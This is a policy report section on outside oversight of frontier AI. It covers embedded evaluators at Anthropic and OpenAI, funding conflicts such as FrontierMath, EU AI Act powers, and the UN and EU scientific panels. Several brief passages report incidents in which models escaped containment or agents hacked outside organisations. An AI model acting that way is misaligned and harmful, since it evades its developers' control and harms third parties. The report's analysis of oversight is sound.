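| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Narrow redactions, which METR can publicly criticise |
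| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve the findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed models and periods | Redactions, and restrictions on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The clearest evidence that OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in which Transluce, one of OpenAI's evaluators, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce's staff were due to start their six weeks in early December and would finish in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. METR will examine only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings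 are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to interview employees. OpenAI replied that standards for such work don't exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Its evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

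These restrictions matter because an evaluator often doesn't know what to ask for. An employee can mention a failed test that appears in none of the documents the company has handed over. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. However, Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold data for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because they are unfavourable.

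Employees must also feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

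Time is another constraint. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or 18 working days between them, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read all of the agents' 70,000 messages and files in that time, each investigator would have had to read about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Apollo's six people will have about 520 working days between them over four months, nearly 30 times as many as the Hugging Face investigators had.

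METR's November finding about the pace of Anthropic's progress depended partly on access to unreleased models. But more access doesn't fix weaknesses in the tests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the employee-level access it gives an NGO to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In both cases, the outside reviewers get desks and access to internal systems. But Anthropic, unlike a bank, chooses its reviewers and decides whether they may stay.

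### Legal powers

The European Commission has powers that neither government institute has. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a developer to provide documents and information by a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. A company that ignores a demand or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

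In the spring, Commission officials could only negotiate with Anthropic over Mythos Preview. With the new powers, they could turn a refusal into a legal dispute. The Commission has published little about its use of these powers, so it's too early to judge how fully companies answer binding requests.

The powers also have gaps. They cover models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside them. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules. Officials have to know what to request, which is harder for them than for someone working inside the company. The Commission may see more than an outside evaluator, but it may be able to publish less because it must protect trade secrets.

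From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law known as SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The law relies on these audits instead of giving the state's own staff access. Audits will no longer be voluntary, but if developers can choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor may lose the next contract to a more lenient one.

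### Who pays

The best-known dispute about the independence of an AI benchmark concerned funding. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. That day, Epoch AI published a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its support.

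In January 2025 a contractor complained publicly that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake. He said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around when o3 launched, and that it should have negotiated harder.

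Epoch AI then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI also arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems, so that it could compare a model's results on those problems with its results on the others.

A set of 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. A model that solved 25% of the other 250 could easily score between about 12% and 38% on the 50 by chance. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and its later GPT-5.2 Pro did better on Tier 4 problems whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld than on those OpenAI could see. But in December 2024, a reader comparing o3 with a competitor's model had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had seen most of the answers. Disclosure from the start would have let readers take this into account,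 even if OpenAI had still paid.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although *Clarifying METR's auditing role* records that companies have given it non-public access and compute credits. Similarly, OpenAI pays for computing and equipment for Transluce's work there, but not for the staff. These arrangements remove one reason to please a company but not the fear of losing access, which may matter more to an organisation whose work depends on seeing unreleased models.

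Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has closer financial ties to the company it assesses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard even if its staff did excellent work, because a harsh report could put its other business with Anthropic at risk.

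Companies can also offer to buy an evaluator after choosing it. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator negotiating a sale to the company it was assessing would be hard to regard as independent.

### How monitoring bodies end

The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Committees requested most of the studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the work. The office produced about 750 studies before it closed in September 1995, after Congress stopped funding it.

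The new Republican majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and supporters of closure argued that the office duplicated other agencies' work and reported too slowly. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of the legislative budget. Some later accounts attribute the closure to resentment of its sceptical reports on missile defence in the 1980s. Others suggest that it served committee leaders so closely that most members had little reason to defend it. Both explanations are plausible interpretations, but only the budget cut and the arguments for it are on record. Working on request had given the office an audience in Congress but did not protect it when control of Congress changed.

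Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its AI Barometer, an expert ranking of AI's opportunities and risks by sector, in June 2020 and December 2021, but never produced a third edition. The government disbanded the centre's advisory board in September 2023 and renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. The last Barometer had come out more than two years earlier, so the renaming doesn't explain why the series ended, but the new name suggests that ministers were more interested in spreading the use of AI than in listing its risks.

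The European Commission's AI Watch, which tracked AI across the EU, seems to have become inactive. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute credited AI Watch with producing work suited to policymakers and listed its index as annual, but cited the edition for 2021. AI Watch did not clearly explain in public why the work stopped. The Commission may have moved its experts to enforcing new digital laws, but this is a guess.

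The British and American testing institutes survived with new names and narrower aims. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government gave national security as its reason. Some observers saw the change as an attempt to please the Trump administration, which fits the timing, but the institute kept its role in testing frontier models.

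The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship, and told the centre to focus on national security and assess foreign competitors' systems. In a July plan, the White House asked it to evaluate Chinese models, and its DeepSeek evaluation followed within months. The government that paid for the work also chose what to evaluate, which is the problem Stix describes, although the results may be accurate.

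### What the cases support

These cases are few and are not a random sample, since closures and scandals leave a longer public record than monitoring bodies that continue without incident. Stix's 2021 examples of analysers are a somewhat fairer sample, because she picked them before anyone knew what would happen to them. Of the four that were continuing services or publications, the European Parliament's Think Tank and Stanford's AI Index still exist, the AI Barometer ended, and AI Watch appears to have ended. The two that still exist belong to a parliament and a university, while the other two belonged to executive bodies, whose priorities could change more quickly. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, however, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed even though it belonged to a legislature.

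The cases more strongly support a modest rule about disclosure. An evaluator can't always get the access it wants, but it can insist on the right to report what it requested and what the company refused. Transluce has that right at OpenAI, and METR can publicly challenge Anthropic's redactions. Epoch AI's original agreement barred it from disclosing who was paying, so readers couldn't judge how much the funding source mattered.

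## Monitoring and coordinating bodies side by side

Outside evaluators work under agreements that a company can change within months. A public body's founding text usually lasts longer and determines who chooses the members, what they may decide and who must respond to their findings. The UN and the EU each gave monitoring and coordination to separate bodies, while the OECD and the Austrian government combine the two.

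| Body | Who chooses its members | What it may decide | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The content of its own reports | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all governments and other interested groups | Nothing binding | A summary by its two co-chairs each year |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Whether to send an alert about a model | Advice to the AI Office and national authorities |
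| EU AI Board | The member states | Its own advice, but not whether the AI Office acts on an alert | Advice on applying the AI Act |

### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, established both UN bodies. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality.

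More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel, and the Assembly approved the final list by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The other 74 of the UN's 193 member states abstained or didn't vote.

The Panel's members elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments can give the co-chairs their views in the Assembly up to twice a year, but they have no right to approve the reports.

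Governments kept other kinds of influence. They restricted both bodies to non-military AI and can reconsider both mandates during the Assembly session that starts in September 2027, possibly after only two annual reports. The secretariat has to work within existing UN resources, and the resolution encourages states, foundations and companies to contribute more. An AI company could help fund the Panel, but the contribution would have to be public.

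The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year so that governments and others can discuss international cooperation and share what has worked. The Panel must present its annual report there, which is the only formal link between the two bodies. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* argues that this link grounds political talks in independent science.

### What the Geneva meeting did with the Panel's report

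The Panel released its first report on 1 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the report was going to every government that morning and that the Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action" (*Press conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, so national officials had three working days to read the report, including the day of its release.

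The meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allotted one hour to the Panel's presentation and then two hours to the first session of government speeches.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence". UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, outlines them:

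- AI is promising, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

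The co-chairs could have written most of this without the Panel. Governments adopted the resolution before the Panel had any members, and it already listed capacity gaps, human rights and the compatibility of national approaches as topics for the Dialogue. The first area repeats the resolution's list of "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical" implications word for word. Child protection is the main exception, because the Panel's report covers children's safety and the resolution doesn't mention children, but governments had their own reasons to raise that subject.

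According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, the Panel's main warning was that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The summary doesn't list that warning among the four areas on which governments were converging. Someone may well have raised it in Geneva, since the summary also covers the wider discussion.

The omission could matter in May 2027, when the second Dialogue is in New York. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The resolution requires them to take into account the earlier summaries and contributions from other stakeholders, but doesn't mention the Panel's reports. If a finding is missing from the Geneva summary, the Panel or a government will have to raise it again.

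Before the Geneva meeting, Egriselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, said the process aimed at tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. There is no clear evidence yet that any government has changed a policy because of the Panel's report.

### The EU's scientific panel and the AI Board

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set up a panel of up to 60 experts, whom the European Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. If enough qualified people apply, each EU member state has between one and three experts, as do Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. An expert can't be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The members listed in the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* include Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's panel, and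 Charlotte Stix, who devised the four roles for AI institutions.

Representatives of the EU member states meet regularly in the AI Board to follow how governments are applying the AI Act, according to TRT Haber's *AB ülkeleri yapay zeka kurallarını görüşecek*. Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, chaired the board's meeting on 18 November 2026.

The panel's strongest power is to send a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model. It can do so if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the act's conditions for systemic risk. The process has several steps:

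1. Members prepare the alert, on their own initiative if they wish, and a majority of the panel approves it. With 60 members, that means at least 31.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, for example by demanding information or evaluating the model, or to close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first.
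3. Before acting, the AI Office informs the AI Board. It doesn't need the Board's consent.
4. Three panel members advise the Commission on the measure.

The panel's findings therefore go first to an enforcer, and the coordinating body learns of them later, but before the enforcer acts. The UN panel's findings go directly to a coordinating body that has no enforcement power.

The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. A third of the members must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the company supplies the data, only three panel members may see it. The other 57 would probably have to rely on their colleagues' account when voting on any resulting alert.

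This route could take eight weeks if the AI Office takes its full two weeks to approve a request, the company gets three weeks to answer, the panel needs a week to read the answer and vote, and the AI Office takes two more weeks to process the alert. By comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute, which already had access, reported on Mythos Preview within six days.

The rules protect the panel from companies and national governments better than from the Commission. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat. Experts are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests, so any alert they prepared on their own initiative would be unpaid work. They would be least likely to get a paid request to investigate a danger they thought the AI Office itself had overlooked.

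### Whether the panel has issued an alert

In July 2025 the journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the panel to monitor general-purpose models during the year before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

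The panel doesn't appear to have issued an alert since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work so far without mentioning one. The panel could have issued one confidentially, because the rules allow the Commission to withhold advice that contains trade secrets.

The most likely explanation is that the Commission was already acting. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information under the act, including questions about security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Its members then contributed questions to requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies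 to report every case in which a model had escaped containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

This is better evidence of influence than anything from the UN so far, because the panel's expertise went into a legally binding request. But the Commission doesn't say which questions came from the panel, or whether the AI Office would have asked them anyway.

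Legal uncertainty could also limit the effect of a future alert. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it wasn't clear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. If the Act doesn't cover them, the AI Office might have to close an alert about such an incident even if the panel was right about the danger.

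### Bodies that do both jobs

The OECD monitors AI policy through its observatory, OECD.AI, which publishes a policy database. It also hosts the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), through which governments cooperate on responsible AI. According to *International AI Institutions*, France and Canada first imagined the partnership in 2018 as a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC. By the time it launched in 2020, it had become a forum for putting principles into practice.

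The OECD and GPAI merged their work in July 2024. The combined partnership had 44 member countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The EU is also a member but isn't included in the count. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46. The OECD calls its observatory the main way these governments put the OECD's AI principles into practice, so it presents monitoring as support for coordination. In its public account of the partnership, the OECD doesn't explain who chooses the projects or how the observatory's findings become joint decisions.

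Austria's government combines monitoring and coordination in a single committee. The AI Policy Forum dates from 2021 and has members from all twelve federal ministries, according to the OECD's *AI Policy Forum* (2025). The Federal Chancellery and the ministry then responsible for climate and innovation chaired it. The forum helps write the national AI strategy, coordinates the ministries' work on it, and monitors whether they carry it out. It also holds an annual meeting for researchers, businesses and the public. The OECD's database classifies the forum only as a coordination body, so a search by label for monitoring bodies could miss it.

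This arrangement can be efficient. If the education ministry is a year late with a training programme, the forum's members will probably know before any outside auditor does, and they include the officials who can fix the problem. But the education ministry's representative also helps to decide how the forum describes the delay, and the other ministries may be lenient if their own projects are late. The entry mentions no published monitoring results, so it doesn't show whether the forum has ever reported a failure or changed a programme because of one.

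The governments' testing institutes have a looser arrangement. In 2024 they founded what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which they share testing methods. The network coordinates monitoring bodies rather than government policies. If two institutes run the same test in the same way, each can check the other's result, and a third country can use both results. But a flaw in a shared method affects every institute that uses it. If every institute had adopted SWE-bench Verified, they would all have marked some correct solutions as wrong, and their agreement would have made the error harder to notice.

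### Strengthening existing institutions

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue that governments should strengthen existing institutions instead of creating ambitious new ones. They see two kinds of obstacle to new bodies. First, states distrust each other because they treat AI as a source of economic and military advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, for instance, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. Second, international institutions already work badly. They have more members and harder problems than when governments designed them, and their mandates overlap.

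They recommend coordinating existing institutions better and giving them more capacity. They expect improvements in one policy area to encourage improvements in others, and think a loose set of institutions can adapt more easily to a fast-changing technology.

The OECD's merger with GPAI is close to what they recommend. A year later, the UN instead created two new bodies, but neither can bind a government and both depend on existing UN staff. The lopsided vote for the Panel's members suggests that governments will accept a new institution if it can't force them to do anything.

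Roberts and colleagues also provide evidence against relying on existing institutions. They report that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's agreement on AI ethics had worked with the organisation to put its policy tools into practice, and that even GPAI, with a much smaller membership, had made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful measures. More staff might help governments that want to act but lack expertise, though it would do little about governments that signed because the text required nothing of them.

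Their argument is stronger for coordination than for monitoring. They note that separate efforts to write authoritative AI principles have led to harmful fragmentation, because governments and companies have to choose between competing texts. Separate measurements do less harm, because if two institutes get different results for the same model, the disagreement can reveal a faulty test. Governments therefore have good reason to merge overlapping forums, but much less reason to merge the bodies that give them evidence.

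### The case for separation and the case for combination

The main argument for separating monitoring from coordination is that governments can't bargain over the findings. The UN's experience supports this argument. The Panel's warning about safeguards reached every government in the Panel's own words, although it wasn't among the four points of convergence in Geneva. If one body had written a single text for both purposes, governments might have removed the warning or weakened it until all of them could accept it.

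Separation should also free a monitoring body to study countries and subjects outside a coordinating body's membership, though the evidence is mixed. The OECD combines the roles, yet its policy database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, compared with GPAI's 46 countries. But its AI Index covers only OECD members, which leaves out China. The UN separates the roles, but governments still excluded military AI from the monitoring body's mandate in the founding resolution, so a mandate can restrict research as much as membership can.

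Supporters of combining monitoring and coordination argue that findings are more likely to inform decisions if the same institution produces and uses them. Austria's forum has the shortest possible route from finding to decision, but there is no public evidence of what it has achieved. The EU's rules show that separate bodies can also be firmly connected, since the AI Office must answer an alert within two weeks. At the UN, by contrast, the Panel presents its report, but no government or co-chair has to respond to any particular finding.

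The Assembly could require the Dialogue's co-chairs to list the Panel's main findings and record whether governments discussed each one and what they proposed to do about it. This would not give governments control over the science. A government could still reject a finding, but it would have to do so openly.

Combining monitoring and coordination in one body has a clearer advantage in collecting data. The OECD's national contact points have some reason to report their governments' policies, because those governments also use the results. The UN's panel has no such network. The EU's panel can access companies' private data only if the AI Office agrees.

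An organisation that depends on its members for data has less freedom to criticise them, because it will need their reports again. However, nobody has shown that governments asked the OECD to soften its criticism.

*International AI Institutions* leaves open whether AI needs an institution with a dual mandate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear technology and inspects its use. These cases support a more limited combination, in which governments supply data and must respond to the findings but have no say in their wording. The EU's panel comes closest to this, but it is less independent than the UN's panel because the Commission controls its appointments, pay and access to data.
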